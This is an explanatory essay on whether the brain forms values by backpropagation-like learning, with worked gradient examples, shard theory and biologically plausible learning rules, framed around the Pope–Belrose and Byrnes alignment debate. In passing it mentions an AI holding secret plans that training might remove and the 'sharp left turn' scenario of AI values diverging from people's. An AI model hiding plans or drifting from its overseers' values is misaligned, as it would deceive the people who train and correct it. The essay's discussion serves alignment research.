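# Does the brain form human values by backpropagation or something like it?

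## Gradients, synapses and the question at issue

Backpropagation is the algorithm that trains almost every large artificial neural network. When a network makes an error, the algorithm calculates how much each connection contributed to it, so that small adjustments to the connections can reduce the error. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in 1986, and neuroscientists almost immediately began to argue over whether a brain could do anything similar. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* recounts that Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, thought it unlikely. Others have spent the decades since looking for a version that living neurons could run.

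Researchers on AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, have more recently joined the argument. Humans are the one known case of a learning system that ends up with human values, so the way they get them might hold a lesson for alignment. The alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose think the lesson is encouraging, because the brain's reward system shapes a person's values by changing the brain's connections directly, much as training changes an artificial network. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Parts of his reply address the terms "black box" and "white box" and what, if anything, people can learn from the human case, though he counts both topics among his smaller disagreements with them.

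### Value formation

Value formation is the process by which a person comes to have lasting motives and standards, such as caring for friends or prizing honesty, as distinct from learning a skill or acquiring a factual belief. For example, a four-year-old girl has a bag of sweets to split with her brother and keeps most of them. Her parents scold her for this and praise her when she splits the bag evenly, and for a while she does so whenever they are in the room. At eight she splits it evenly when nobody is looking, and she objects when a teacher gives another child less than his share, although she gains nothing by objecting. She could already count at four and knew what her parents wanted, but by eight she has come to care whether the shares are fair.

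Several things could have produced the change. The praise may have trained it. She may have been born with a dislike of getting less than others, which spread to other people's losses once she could picture their disappointment. Or she may have copied an older cousin whom she admired. The girl is invented and proves nothing, but a theory of value formation should be able to explain what changed in her head between the ages of four and eight, and what caused it.

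Synapses are the junctions through which one neuron passes signals to another. Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, describe changes in synaptic strength as one of the leading candidates for the physical basis of lasting change in perception and behaviour, since many synapses change easily and the changes can persist. They add that nobody has yet precisely linked these changes to the behaviour they are supposed to explain. The link is missing even for fairly simple behaviour, and so also for values such as fairness.

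### Backpropagation on two connections

An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection, and its counterpart in a brain is the strength of a synapse. To improve the weights, a learning procedure needs a measure of how wrong the output is, called the loss. The gradient lists, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight alone changed slightly. The general problem is credit assignment, which means working out which of many connections should change after a good or bad result. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, compares it to asking which moves won or lost a game of chess.

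The smallest network that shows the problem has two connections in a row. An input of 1 passes through the weight w1 = 0.5 to a middle neuron, whose activity is 0.5. That activity passes through the weight w2 = 2 to an output neuron, whose activity is 1. The target output is 2. The loss is half the squared error, so it starts at ½ × (2 − 1)² = 0.5.

Backpropagation begins at the output and works towards the input.

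1. The loss changes with the output at a rate of output minus target, which is 1 − 2 = −1. Raising the output a little lowers the loss by the same small amount.
2. The output equals w2 times the middle neuron's activity of 0.5, so a change in w2 moves the output by half as much. The gradient for w2 is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5.
3. A change in the middle neuron's activity moves the output by w2, that is, by twice as much. The loss therefore changes with that activity at a rate of −1 × 2 = −2.
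4. The middle neuron's activity equals w1 times the input, and the input is 1. The gradient for w1 is −2 × 1 = −2.

Both numbers are negative, so raising either weight would reduce the loss, and raising w1 would reduce it four times as much. Gradient descent moves every weight against its gradient by a small fraction of that gradient, called the learning rate. With a rate of 0.1, w1 goes from 0.5 to 0.7 and w2 from 2 to 2.05. The output becomes 0.7 × 2.05 = 1.435, and the loss falls by roughly two thirds, to about 0.16. In a deeper network, steps 3 and 4 repeat from layer to layer, and one backward sweep gives the gradient for every weight.

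Step 3 is hard to reconcile with biology because the change to w1 depends on the value of w2. Suppose that w2 had been −2. The output would have been −1, the rate in step 1 would have been −3, and the gradient for w1 would have been −3 × −2 = +6, so w1 should decrease. The first connection would still receive the same input, and the middle neuron would respond just as strongly. The correct change to w1 reverses direction because of a number stored at another synapse, further along. The best-known biological objection to backpropagation is that it is unclear how a living neuron could get that number.

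*Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) starts with the crudest way to find a gradient without backpropagation, which is to change one weight slightly, run the network again and see whether the loss fell. Raising w1 from 0.5 to 0.51 lifts the output to 1.02 and lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.4802, a fall of 1.98 per unit of weight. This is very close to the 2 that backpropagation gives, and the method doesn't require knowing w2. But it is slow, because each weight needs its own trial while all the others are held fixed.

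Changing all the weights at once avoids having to test them one by one, but it makes it hard to tell which changes helped. If w1 rises by 0.01 and w2 falls by 0.01, the loss falls to about 0.485. A learner that saw only this result would credit both changes, even though lowering w2 raised the loss and the change to w1 more than made up for it. Such mistakes average out, but in a large network this takes a very large number of trials. Marblestone and colleagues report that changing all the weights together is about as slow per trial as changing them in turn. Varying the activity of neurons instead of the strength of synapses works better, because the noise then grows with the number of neurons, which is far smaller than the number of synapses. Backpropagation avoids this noise by computing the exact gradient for a given input and target in one sweep.

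### How gradient-like is an update?

A rule can therefore follow the gradient without computing it, and it can follow it closely or loosely. The usual measure of how closely is the cosine of the angle between the update that the rule makes and the direction of steepest descent, which is the gradient with its signs reversed. Both are arrows with one coordinate per weight:

cosine = (update · descent direction) ÷ (length of update × length of descent direction)

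The dot means multiplying the coordinates pair by pair and adding the products. For the two-connection chain, the descent direction is (2, 0.5). Some possible small updates compare with it as follows.

| Update to (w1, w2) | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| The backpropagation step, (0.2, 0.05) | 1 | 0° |
| The same rise for both, (0.1, 0.1) | 0.86 | 31° |
| The muddled pair above, (0.01, −0.01) | 0.51 | 59° |
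| A rise in w2 alone, (0, 0.1) | 0.24 | 76° |
| A fall in w1 alone, (−0.1, 0) | −0.97 | 166° |

Bredenberg and Savin explain why this is the right thing to measure. For a small update, the change in the loss is approximately the dot product of the gradient and the update. The loss falls only if that product is negative, which means the update has a positive cosine with the descent direction. Among small updates of equal length, the fall in the loss is proportional to the cosine, so raising w2 alone reduces the loss by about a quarter as much as the best step of that size. An update is therefore gradient-like if its cosine is positive on average, and it is more gradient-like the closer that cosine is to 1.

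A network can sometimes learn well from teaching signals that only partly align with those of backpropagation. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, sent errors back to the middle layer of a simulated network through fixed random connections, with no copy of the forward weights. The resulting teaching signals were useless at first, at about 90° to those of backpropagation, but the angle shrank as the forward weights changed. Although it never reached zero, the network learned as fast as one trained by backpropagation. Quanta Magazine reports that the method falls behind in deeper networks and on larger problems, where less accurate updates mean that the network needs far more data.

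The significance of a small cosine also depends on the size of the network. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, which compares the updates of a more brain-like simulated rule with those of backpropagation, points out that two unrelated directions in a space of very many dimensions are almost at right angles. With two weights, a random update often has a large cosine by chance. With a million weights, the typical cosine of a random update is about 0.001. In a network that large, a rule with a cosine of 0.1 would be a poor guide to reducing the error, but chance could not explain the match.

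The angle depends on the units. If w1 is recorded in tenths, so that 0.5 becomes 5, a change of one unit affects the loss a tenth as much. The gradient becomes (−0.2, −0.5), and steepest descent now changes w2 more than w1. The choice of units doesn't affect whether a given update lowers the loss, but it does affect the angle between that update and steepest descent. This matters for the brain because a synapse has no single natural unit of strength. One could count receptors or measure voltages. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* describes two models, from 2007 and 2013, of how a neuron adjusts its own excitability. They share a cost function but predict different behaviour because they use different measures of distance.

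In *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) take the same point much further. They prove that for a wide class of rules that improve some score over time, in small or continuous steps and with setbacks allowed, some way of measuring distance makes the rule steepest descent. So "the brain learns by gradient descent" can mean little more than "the brain gets better at something". It also leaves out how unevenly distance must be measured to make it true. By their formula, raising w2 alone counts as steepest descent only if squared distances in one direction weigh at least 66 times as much as in another. For backpropagation's own step the figure is 1. The claim worth testing in a brain is therefore about how closely synaptic changes match the gradient under some reasonable choice of units.

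### A ladder of teaching signals

The information that reaches a synapse limits how good its update can be. A teaching signal is any signal that guides how neurons change. It is scalar if all neurons receive the same number and vector if different neurons receive different numbers. Teaching signals can be ordered from coarse to fine.

1. Shaping from outside, through the senses. The girl's parents can praise, scold, tell stories and set an example. All of it goes in through her eyes and ears, and her own brain determines which synapses change as a result, if any do.
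2. One number broadcast to all neurons. A signal inside the brain reports that things went better or worse than expected, and every neuron gets the same report. Dopamine, a chemical messenger that some neurons release over wide areas, is the usual candidate.
3. Different numbers for groups of neurons. One group might receive news about food, another about a clumsy movement, another about a parent's approval.
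4. A number for each neuron. On the two-connection chain, the middle neuron would receive a 2: raise your activity, and the loss falls at twice that rate.
5. An exact value for each synapse, which is the full gradient.

In a network of a thousand neurons with a thousand incoming synapses each, the broadcast has one number, the neuron-by-neuron signal has a thousand, and the full gradient has a million.

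Going from a number per neuron to a value per synapse is a small step, because a synapse can multiply its neuron's number by the input it has just carried, and both are available at the synapse. In the chain, this gives 2 × 1, the correct change for w1. Lillicrap and colleagues use this kind of rule, so their scheme needs only one teaching signal per neuron, and a brain would not need a separate one for every synapse.

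The hard part is giving each neuron its own error signal instead of sending the same signal to all of them. In the same network, Lillicrap and colleagues also tried a form of reward learning that sent every neuron the same signal. It learned slowly, while the two methods that sent each neuron its own error quickly drove the loss towards zero. That network was tiny and its neurons were purely linear, but the noise that Marblestone and colleagues describe gets worse as networks grow, so there is reason to expect a wider gap in a network the size of a brain.

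The ladder ranks signals, not the changes they produce, and this distinction matters for the word "targeted", which is common in the alignment debate. Suppose the parents' praise triggers a broadcast burst of dopamine, and each synapse multiplies it by a trace of its own recent activity. Only synapses that were active when the girl split the sweets will change. These changes are targeted in the sense that different synapses change by different amounts, but they fall well short of changing each synapse according to its effect on the outcome, because many synapses were active at that moment for unrelated reasons. A brain may also use several kinds of signal on the ladder together. Etter suggests that global and local error signals may be impossible to separate in biological networks.

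In the discussion of *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Belrose says that her arguments hold so long as people align AI by "some kind of white-box optimization", as opposed to carrot-and-stick incentives or clever prompting. This puts her line low on the ladder, since carrots and sticks belong on the bottom rung with the girl's parents, and everything above that happens inside the skull. But "white-box" can refer to reading a system's parts, changing them one at a time, or computing how each affects an objective, and a signal can originate inside the skull without making all three possible.

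### Two questions

People tend to conflate two questions in this debate. The mechanism question is whether some part of the brain learns in a gradient-like way. The values question is whether a person's values come from that learning.

Whether the brain learns by something like backpropagation is still an open question. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, O'Reilly (2026) argues that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, closely approximates backpropagation, and that only one current theory explains how. Few neuroscientists would put it so strongly, and he calls his own conclusion deliberately provocative. On his account, the neocortex learns from the difference between what it predicted and what arrived a fraction of a second later. If he is right in every detail, this could explain how the girl's brain comes to predict that her brother will cry if she keeps the sweets, but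 it does not yet explain why she would mind.

Much of the supporting evidence has the same limit. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* reports that gradient descent in an artificial network is a good model of how a visual area in monkeys changes as they learn to tell objects apart. The paper includes the caveat that gradient descent may not mirror the biological mechanism. Even if it did, the finding would be about object recognition rather than desire.

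Marblestone and colleagues separate the two by proposing that the brain does optimize, but that it generates its own cost functions (called losses in the worked example), which differ between areas and change as the child grows. Their example is a duckling, which imprints on its parent soon after hatching and then uses the stored image to set goals for further learning. Someone who knew exactly how the duckling's synapses follow a cost function would still not know that "stay near that shape" was part of it, or how it got there. An observer could not simply infer the cost function from the finished brain either. Bredenberg and Savin show that infinitely many objectives can share the same best set of weights, and they raise the possibility that a brain is a collection of interacting systems whose goals only partly overlap.

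So the answers can come in any combination. The girl's neocortex might run something close to backpropagation to predict the world, while older parts of her brain, largely fixed by evolution, supply her motives. Or her neocortex might not use anything like backpropagation, and a crude broadcast of reward might still have built her sense of fairness over four years of praise and scolding. In that case Pope and Belrose would be right that reward shapes values from the inside, but the process would only loosely resemble the training of an artificial network. We can draw a conclusion about values from a finding about vision or prediction only if we also assume that the circuits behind a person's motives learn in the same way, and from a signal related to those motives.

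## The view that the reward system shapes values from the inside

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) gives the core of Pope and Belrose's answer to the values question. Almost every organism with a brain, Belrose writes, has an innate reward system that directly updates its neural circuitry as it grows, reinforcing some behaviours and penalizing others. She calls this "a crude form of white box alignment" because the updates are direct, targeted and follow simple rules. She thinks it works very well, since human reward circuitry reliably gives people much the same basic motives, such as empathy for friends and acquaintances, parental instincts and a desire for revenge on anyone who harms them.

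She published this in September 2023. Her passages on raising children reappear almost word for word in *AI is easy to control*, the essay she and Pope published that November.

### What parents can reach

Belrose contrasts the reward system with parents, who can't see which of a child's 86 billion neurons are firing, how they are connected, or how strong their roughly 100 trillion synapses are. Brain scans don't help much because they measure only coarse traces of neural activity, such as blood flow, and electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the neurons. Someone with complete access could calculate exactly which synapses to change to get the behaviour they wanted. Parents instead have to set an example and use rewards and punishments that suit the child's innate drives. The joint essay describes this as "poking and prodding" at the brain's learning algorithms from the outside.

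Belrose is struck by how well the poking and prodding works, since most people absorb the values of their culture and treat others reasonably well. But she considers it unreliable, because parents who push a child's behaviour in one direction can't be sure it will move that way, and children sometimes do the opposite of what they are told just to rebel. In terms of the cosine, a scolding may not move the girl's synapses even roughly in the direction her parents intend.

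Unlike her parents, the girl's own reward system connects to those synapses, and it doesn't have to understand them. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Pope explains that the white-box argument is about one kind of optimization being better at controlling things than another, and has almost nothing to do with working out how a network functions inside. He says this holds even if the person using the optimizer has no idea how the system works. The girl's brain can therefore be a black box to her parents but a white box to her own dopamine neurons, which can help make her fair without having any concept of fairness.

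On this account, parents also influence values through the reward system. Praise from the girl's mother would change the girl's motives because her reward system responds to approval and then alters her synapses.

### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. The reward system changes synapses directly. The senses may carry the news that something good has happened, but a signal inside the skull does the rest. This is an empirical claim, and it would be false if reward altered only a person's mood or momentary activity and left the synapses as they were.
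2. The changes are targeted. Circuits behind rewarded behaviour grow stronger and circuits behind punished behaviour grow weaker. This is also empirical, although anyone who wants to test it must first decide how selective a change has to be to count as targeted, which is a conceptual matter.
3. The rules and reward signals are simple enough for a genome to encode. This is empirical.
4. People end up with similar basic motives, even in very different times and cultures. This is empirical too.
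5. The reward system produces that similarity. This is an empirical claim about causes, and it doesn't follow from the similarity itself. People could also share motives because they inherit the same ready-made circuits, or because all human societies teach some of the same lessons.
6. Therefore, simple signals can fix the motives of an intelligent system if they can change its connections directly. This step is conceptual. It reasons from one working example to what is possible in general, and it assumes that inside access is what makes the example work.

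In the discussion of *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Belrose describes desires as the causal effects of many things, "including your reward circuitry". The argument works only if reward is a large and dependable cause of the motives people share, but other desires can have other causes.

The premise about the genome is based partly on its size. The human genome has about three billion letters, each carrying at most two bits of information, which comes to about one bit for every 17,000 of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. Most of the genome also has nothing to do with the brain, so it cannot contain a list of synaptic strengths. It could still specify some innate circuits, because a short rule can lay down a lot of regular wiring, but it has to leave most of the detail to learning.

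Genes can define what counts as good or bad. The neuroscientist Rolls (2023) proposes that genes specify unlearned rewards and punishers, such as sweet taste and pain, and that animals then work out which actions obtain the rewards and avoid the punishers. A contributor to *Human preferences as RL critic values*, an online discussion of reward learning, thinks this approach made sense for evolution because, in a very complex world, a signal that gradually improves behaviour is more practical than hardwiring the right behaviour in advance.

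Byrnes, Belrose's critic, agrees in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that innate drives are simple compared with a large trained model. He guesses that the ones behind compassion would take "probably hundreds of lines of pseudocode", but he says nobody knows what those lines are and asks why their simplicity should then matter. A commenter suggests that simple drives would be easier to find by experiment.

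Belrose also calls the brain's reward signals easy to trick, which makes her argument stronger. An artificial sweetener, for example, tastes sweet without supplying any sugar, so it can trigger a reward signal meant for food. If signals this crude still give nearly everyone empathy and parental feeling, then shaping motives from the inside must be a powerful method.

Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people try to have as many children as they can, and some writers on AI take this as a sign that training fails to instil its own goal. Belrose replies that humans are aligned to the values their reward system predictably produces in their environment, and that she never said they were aligned to evolution. She imagines an anthropologist observing humans 100,000 years ago, who would have noticed empathy, parental instinct and revenge, and might have correctly predicted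 that these would persist through cultural change because ingrained reward systems produce them.

Pope has also argued against the comparison with evolution. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* reports that he won a $50,000 first prize in September 2023 for an essay on the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which AI suddenly becomes much more powerful and its values diverge from people's. Both of them think training should be compared with what happens in one brain during one life.

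The conclusion is about fixing motives, but a sceptic might answer that reward only teaches people to behave well while someone is handing it out. Belrose defines internalizing a goal as something like continuing to pursue it in new situations, so whether someone has internalized a goal depends on how their learning generalizes. By that standard, the girl internalizes fairness between the ages of four and eight.

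### Shard theory

Pope and Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, had already set out a theory in 2022 of how a person's values could build up from many small updates. They called it shard theory. It assumes that most circuits in the cortex form through learning, which makes it hard for the genome to install a value such as fairness directly. A newborn's cortex doesn't yet contain the concept of fairness, and when the concept forms, it may involve different neurons in every child, so the genome couldn't specify where to attach a motive. The genome can, however, build circuits that trigger reward in response to simpler things, such as a sweet taste.

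According to shard theory, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Over years, this gives a person many separate influences on their decisions, which the theory calls shards. Each shard becomes active in situations like those in which reward strengthened it.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the girl's parents get her to split the sweets twenty times and praise her each time. Each reward adds 0.05 to the link between sharing and whatever else is active in her brain at that moment. She is aware of her mother watching all twenty times, so that link grows to 1. On sixteen of them she is also thinking of how disappointed her brother would be, and that link reaches 0.8. On three she happens to be looking at a red cup, and that link reaches 0.15. Her wish to keep the sweets opposes these links with a strength of 0.6.

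One day she is alone with the bag. She thinks of her brother, and since 0.8 is more than 0.6, she puts half of the sweets aside for him. If she had thought of him on only eight of the twenty occasions, that link would have stopped at 0.4, and she would share only when her mother was watching. Her parents would have given the same praise just as often, but she would have learned a different value.

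In this example, praice gave her a motive that is about her brother, and she never has to want praise for its own sake. A contributor to *Human preferences as RL critic values* illustrates the same separation with heroin. Their reward circuitry would respond to the drug as highly rewarding, yet they don't value it. Because of their personal history, that fact is stored in the actor, the reinforcement learning term for the part of a learning system that chooses actions. Someone who examined only the reward circuitry would lack information needed to work out this person's values.

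### How little the rule has to do

The rule in the example is crude. It credits the red cup, which had nothing to do with the sharing, and it calculates no gradient. Neuroscientists call this kind of rule a three-factor rule, because a synapse changes according to the activity of the neuron before it, the activity of the neuron after it and a third signal such as dopamine.

Pope and Belrose's argument requires only that reward strengthen the right circuits more often than the wrong ones. It doesn't depend on backpropagation. The red cup coincided with praise three times, so its circuits were strengthened a little, while those for the thought of the brother were strengthened much more because that thought was present on most of the occasions that brought praise. Belrose calls the brain's method "crude", and the passage on nature claims only that reward reinforces and penalizes. Elsewhere in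 the essay she makes the bolder claim that gradient descent would remove an AI's secret plans, but her account of human motives doesn't require a reward system that can do that.

### Learned brains and the data they learn from

Shard theory's assumption about the cortex resembles a broader position that Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI, calls the "universal learner" hypothesis. Cannell holds that the brain learns all its significant mental algorithms. The innate part consists of the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits, which he compares to a computer's operating system. The idea goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who found that the cortex has much the same structure throughout. On the rival view, evolved modularity, evolution built much of the mind's machinery as specialized parts, and learning mainly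 adjusts those parts and fills them with information.

If Cannell is right, the premise that reward produces the shared motives becomes easier to believe, because few ready-made circuits could produce them instead. But his hypothesis is about learning in general, and a brain can also learn by predicting what it will see and hear next. So someone could accept the hypothesis and still think that reward plays a small part in forming values.

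Byrnes holds that the brain's algorithms cleanly separate what a person expects from what the person wants. In the discussion of his post, Belrose replies that the two get mixed up all the time and that there is no sharp line between them. If she is right, some of the girl's values could come from learning what people like her normally do.

Byrnes's picture of the brain is nevertheless useful to the optimists. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts out like an untrained artificial network, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which sets the goals and reward signals. The essay endorses the idea that the steering subsystem "teaches and aligns the learner from within", which is very close to Belrose's passage on nature. Byrnes and the optimists agree that innate circuits train the rest of the brain from the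 inside, but they disagree about how precisely those circuits do it and how much depends on having exactly the right ones.

Some commenters in the online debate go further than Pope and Belrose on that last point. One argues that the learning algorithm matters less than the data, especially as the amount of data grows, and that people have to learn most of what Byrnes attributes to the innate reward function. On this view, even a sociopath would develop much better values if someone controlled everything he experienced. This is as optimistic as Belrose's position, but it gives the reward system a smaller role. The girl's fairness would then depend more on her brother, her parents and the cousin she admired than on the particular drives she was born with, and somewhat different drives might have produced it just as well.

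## The view that the cortex approximates backpropagation

Pope and Belrose's argument works even with a crude learning rule, but many theorists think the cortex has a much better one. These theorists think each cortical neuron receives its own teaching signal, close to the one it would get from backpropagation. For decades, many scientists believed this was impossible in living neurons.

Crick (1989), in *The recent excitement about neural networks*, wrote that the new algorithms seemed to promise a fresh approach to the brain, but that most of the networks were "unrealistic in important respects". Five difficulties with backpropagation have been the hardest to resolve. Feedback would have to carry the strengths of the forward connections. Neurons, which can only fire or stay silent, would have to signal negative errors. The network would need separate phases for processing and learning.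 Synapses would need a record of past activity, and they would also need to receive credit for events seconds or minutes earlier.

### Weight transport

In the two-connection chain, the right change to w1 depends on w2, which belongs to a different synapse. Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem. The problem looks much worse at the scale of the brain, since an early visual area would need precise information about billions of synapses in the areas it feeds.

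The information might travel backwards along the axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output. According to Lillicrap and colleagues, Crick noted that backpropagation, taken literally, seems to need fast transfer of this kind. Experiments have since shown that transport in this direction is orders of magnitude slower than neural activity. Alternatively, a second set of connections could carry the information back from the output, with exactly the same strengths as the first set. The cortex has many two-way connections, but neuroscientists don't believe their strengths match that precisely.

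In feedback alignment, a method from Lillicrap and colleagues, the feedback connections don't have to match the forward ones. In the chain, for example, a feedback connection with a fixed strength of 0.7 could replace w2 in the backward direction.

1. The output is 1 and should be 2, so the error is 1.
2. The feedback connection multiplies the error by 0.7, and the middle neuron receives 0.7. Backpropagation would have sent it 2.
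3. The first synapse multiplies 0.7 by its input of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, w1 rises from 0.5 to 0.57.
4. The second synapse is on the output neuron, where the error is directly available. It changes just as it would under backpropagation, from 2 to 2.05.

The output becomes 0.57 × 2.05, or about 1.17, and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.35. Backpropagation lowered the loss to 0.16 in one step. Most of the difference comes from the smaller step, since the direction is close to steepest descent, with a cosine of 0.93. A step in the same direction as long as backpropagation's would have lowered the loss to 0.17.

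Learning is harder when w2 starts at −2. In that case w1 should go down, but the fixed feedback pushes it up, and the loss climbs from 4.5 to about 6.2 over the first three steps. The rise in w1 also makes the middle neuron more active. Because w2 changes in proportion to the error times that activity, it rises faster and faster. It crosses zero on the sixth step, and after the tenth the loss is about 0.015. The feedback connection is still 0.7, but w2 is now positive too, so the teaching signal pushes w1 in the right direction.

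*Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2014) maps where each pair of starting weights ends up in a network with one neuron per layer. Most pairs lead to a solution in which the forward and feedback weights have the same sign. A small region of starting weights leads to a bad solution, which a network can avoid by starting with weights near zero.

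The method also works on harder problems. On MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, it misclassified 2.1% of test images, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation in the same network. When Lillicrap and colleagues randomly deleted half of the forward and feedback connections, it misclassified 2.4%. *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Nøkland, 2016) simplified the wiring by sending the output error straight to each hidden layer through separate random connections. In networks where every neuron connects to all those in the next layer, this worked nearly as well as backpropagation on the digits and on a set of small colour photographs.

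However, *Convergence and Alignment of Gradient Descent with Random Backpropagation Weights* (2021) analyzed two-layer networks and found that the weights aligned with the random feedback only if training included regularization, which usually means a penalty for large weights. Feedback alignment also still needs a separate pathway to deliver errors that can be positive or negative, as Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) point out in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*.

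### Negative errors

A neuron can't fire at a negative rate, so it can't signal a negative error directly. It could instead signal errors as changes from a normal rate. If ten spikes a second meant "no error", twelve would mean +2 and eight would mean −2. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* explains why this works badly with a single neuron. As learning proceeds, errors shrink towards zero, and random variation in firing is more and more likely to flip the sign. An error of +0.2 would call for 10.2 spikes a second, and a neuron whose rate varies by one or two would often signal a negative error instead, weakening synapses that should grow stronger. Averaging over many neurons would reduce the noise, but every ordinary neuron would then need its own group of error neurons, and anatomists have found no such pairing in the cortex.

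A more promising idea is to keep the error inside the neuron whose synapses it would change. Pyramidal neurons, the cortex's main excitatory cells, receive input from the senses mostly on the dendrites around the cell body. Feedback from higher areas arrives mostly on the apical dendrite, a long branch that reaches towards the surface of the brain. The tip of this branch is electrically remote from the cell body, so feedback can build up there without much effect on the neuron's output. Enough feedback can set off a plateau potential, a prolonged rise in voltage that reaches the cell body and can change synapses.

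*Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* describes a simulation of this arrangement. The network first receives an image for about 50 to 60 milliseconds, while each hidden neuron's apical dendrite collects feedback from the output layer. That feedback then sets the size of a plateau potential. Next, a teaching current forces the correct output neuron, say the one for "9", to fire as fast as it can and silences the others. This changes the feedback, which sets the size of a second plateau potential. Each hidden neuron's error is the second plateau minus the first, so it can be negative even though neither plateau is.

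With no hidden layer, the network misclassified 8.3% of digits. Adding a hidden layer of 500 neurons reduced the error to 4.1%, which suggests that the layer was receiving useful teaching signals. The feedback weights were random and fixed, as in feedback alignment. However, the simulation relies on an assumed teaching current, and according to the paper, nobody knows whether the brain has one.

Plateau potentials can also make the cell body fire in bursts, which are rapid clusters of spikes. One axon could then carry two signals, a scheme called burst coding. The overall firing rate would carry the neuron's ordinary activity, and the share of spikes that came in bursts would carry the teaching signal. More bursts than usual would strengthen synapses, and fewer would weaken them. A neuron could then pass its error to the neurons below it without a separate pathway, provided the synapses between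 them respond differently to bursts and single spikes.

### Separate phases

The simulation with segregated dendrites still compares two moments, one without the teaching current and one with it. Backpropagation on a computer has more sharply separated phases, because activity travels forward and then errors travel back without disturbing it. Bartunov and colleagues knew of no evidence that straightforwardly supported such phases in the brain. They also doubted methods in which a network has to settle into a stable state before it can learn, because settling is slow and a brain has to react in real time.

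One solution is to compare the two signals at the same time but in different places. *Dendritic cortical microcircuits approximate the backpropagation algorithm* (Sacramento, Bengio and colleagues, 2018) models this with interneurons, local cells that inhibit the apical dendrites of neighbouring cells. The interneurons learn to cancel the feedback that normally arrives there, leaving only unexpected feedback.

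In the chain example, suppose that the feedback connection has a strength of 2, the same as w2. While the output is 1, the apical dendrite of the middle neuron receives 2 × 1 = 2 units of excitation, which the interneuron has learned to cancel with 2 units of inhibition. A teaching signal then nudges the output a tenth of the way towards its target of 2, from 1 to 1.1. The excitation rises to 2.2 while the inhibition stays at 2, leaving 0.2. This is a tenth of the signal that backpropagation would send, because the nudge is a tenth of the error. If the target had been 0, the nudge would have lowered the output to 0.9 and left −0.2. The leftover voltage slightly changes the middle neuron's firing, and its incoming synapses adjust according to the difference between that firing and what their input alone would have produced. Ordinary signals and errors can both flow continuously.

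Sacramento and colleagues prove that this rule matches backpropagation, apart from a scaling factor, if the feedback is very weak and has the same weights as the forward connections. But weak feedback makes the error shrink at every layer. If each layer passes on a tenth of it, the error falls to a thousandth after three layers. A computer can make up for this with larger learning rates, but in a noisy neuron a signal that faint might disappear.

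Their simulations depended less on these conditions than the proof did. With strong feedback through fixed random weights, a small network learned to imitate another network while everything ran continuously. A larger network misclassified 1.96% of handwritten digits, against 1.53% for a standard one trained by backpropagation. To save computing time, however, the digit simulation computed all the forward activity first, then nudged the output and went through the layers in reverse order. So the evidence that the model can work without phases comes mainly from the imitation task.

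In *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, Galloni, Peddada and colleagues (2025) built a stricter version called dendritic target propagation. Their network has separate excitatory and inhibitory cells, and no synapse can switch from one kind to the other the way weights in artificial networks can. The leftover signal in each apical dendrite sets the size and direction of the changes at the neuron's synapses. It also nudges the neuron's firing up or down, which carries the correction to the layer below. The method also worked when the upward and downward connections started with different weights and learned separately.

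The network depends heavily on its interneurons. When Galloni and colleagues left the inputs to the interneurons at random, unlearned values, the inhibition no longer cancelled the feedback. The excitatory synapses then changed in poor directions, and the network classified images badly. If the cortex works this way, its interneurons have to learn too, and experimenters can look for this. The network still settles before the teaching input arrives, so it reduces the need for separate phases but doesn't quite remove it.

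### Learning from a prediction and its outcome

Other theorists keep the two phases and look for them in the brain. In their models, the whole network passes through two states of activity, and each synapse changes according to the difference between them.

Equilibrium propagation is one such method. The network settles, something pushes its output gently towards the target, and it settles again. For the chain, let h be the activity of the middle neuron and y that of the output neuron. Suppose that the network settles wherever this sum is smallest:

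½(h − w1)² + ½(y − w2 × h)²

With no push, the network settles at its usual values, h = 0.5 and y = 1. A push adds the term 0.01 × ½(y − 2)², which favours outputs near the target of 2. The network then settles at about h = 0.519 and y = 1.048. The rise in h divided by the push's strength, 0.01, is 1.90, close to the 2 that backpropagation sends. A push ten times as strong gives 1.33, which is much less accurate. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) classes equilibrium propagation with methods that give exact gradients only under particular conditions or in a limit. In the chain, the limit is a push of almost no strength. This creates a trade-off for a brain, because a weaker push gives a more accurate result but a smaller change for noisy neurons to register. The push of 0.01 raised the middle neuron's activity by less than 4%.

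O'Reilly proposes a two-state theory that specifies a location in the brain, a rhythm and a chemistry. He calls it the temporal derivative model, because the teaching signal is a change in activity over time. Much of the process takes place between the cortex and the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, which is a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. One cycle takes about 200 milliseconds.

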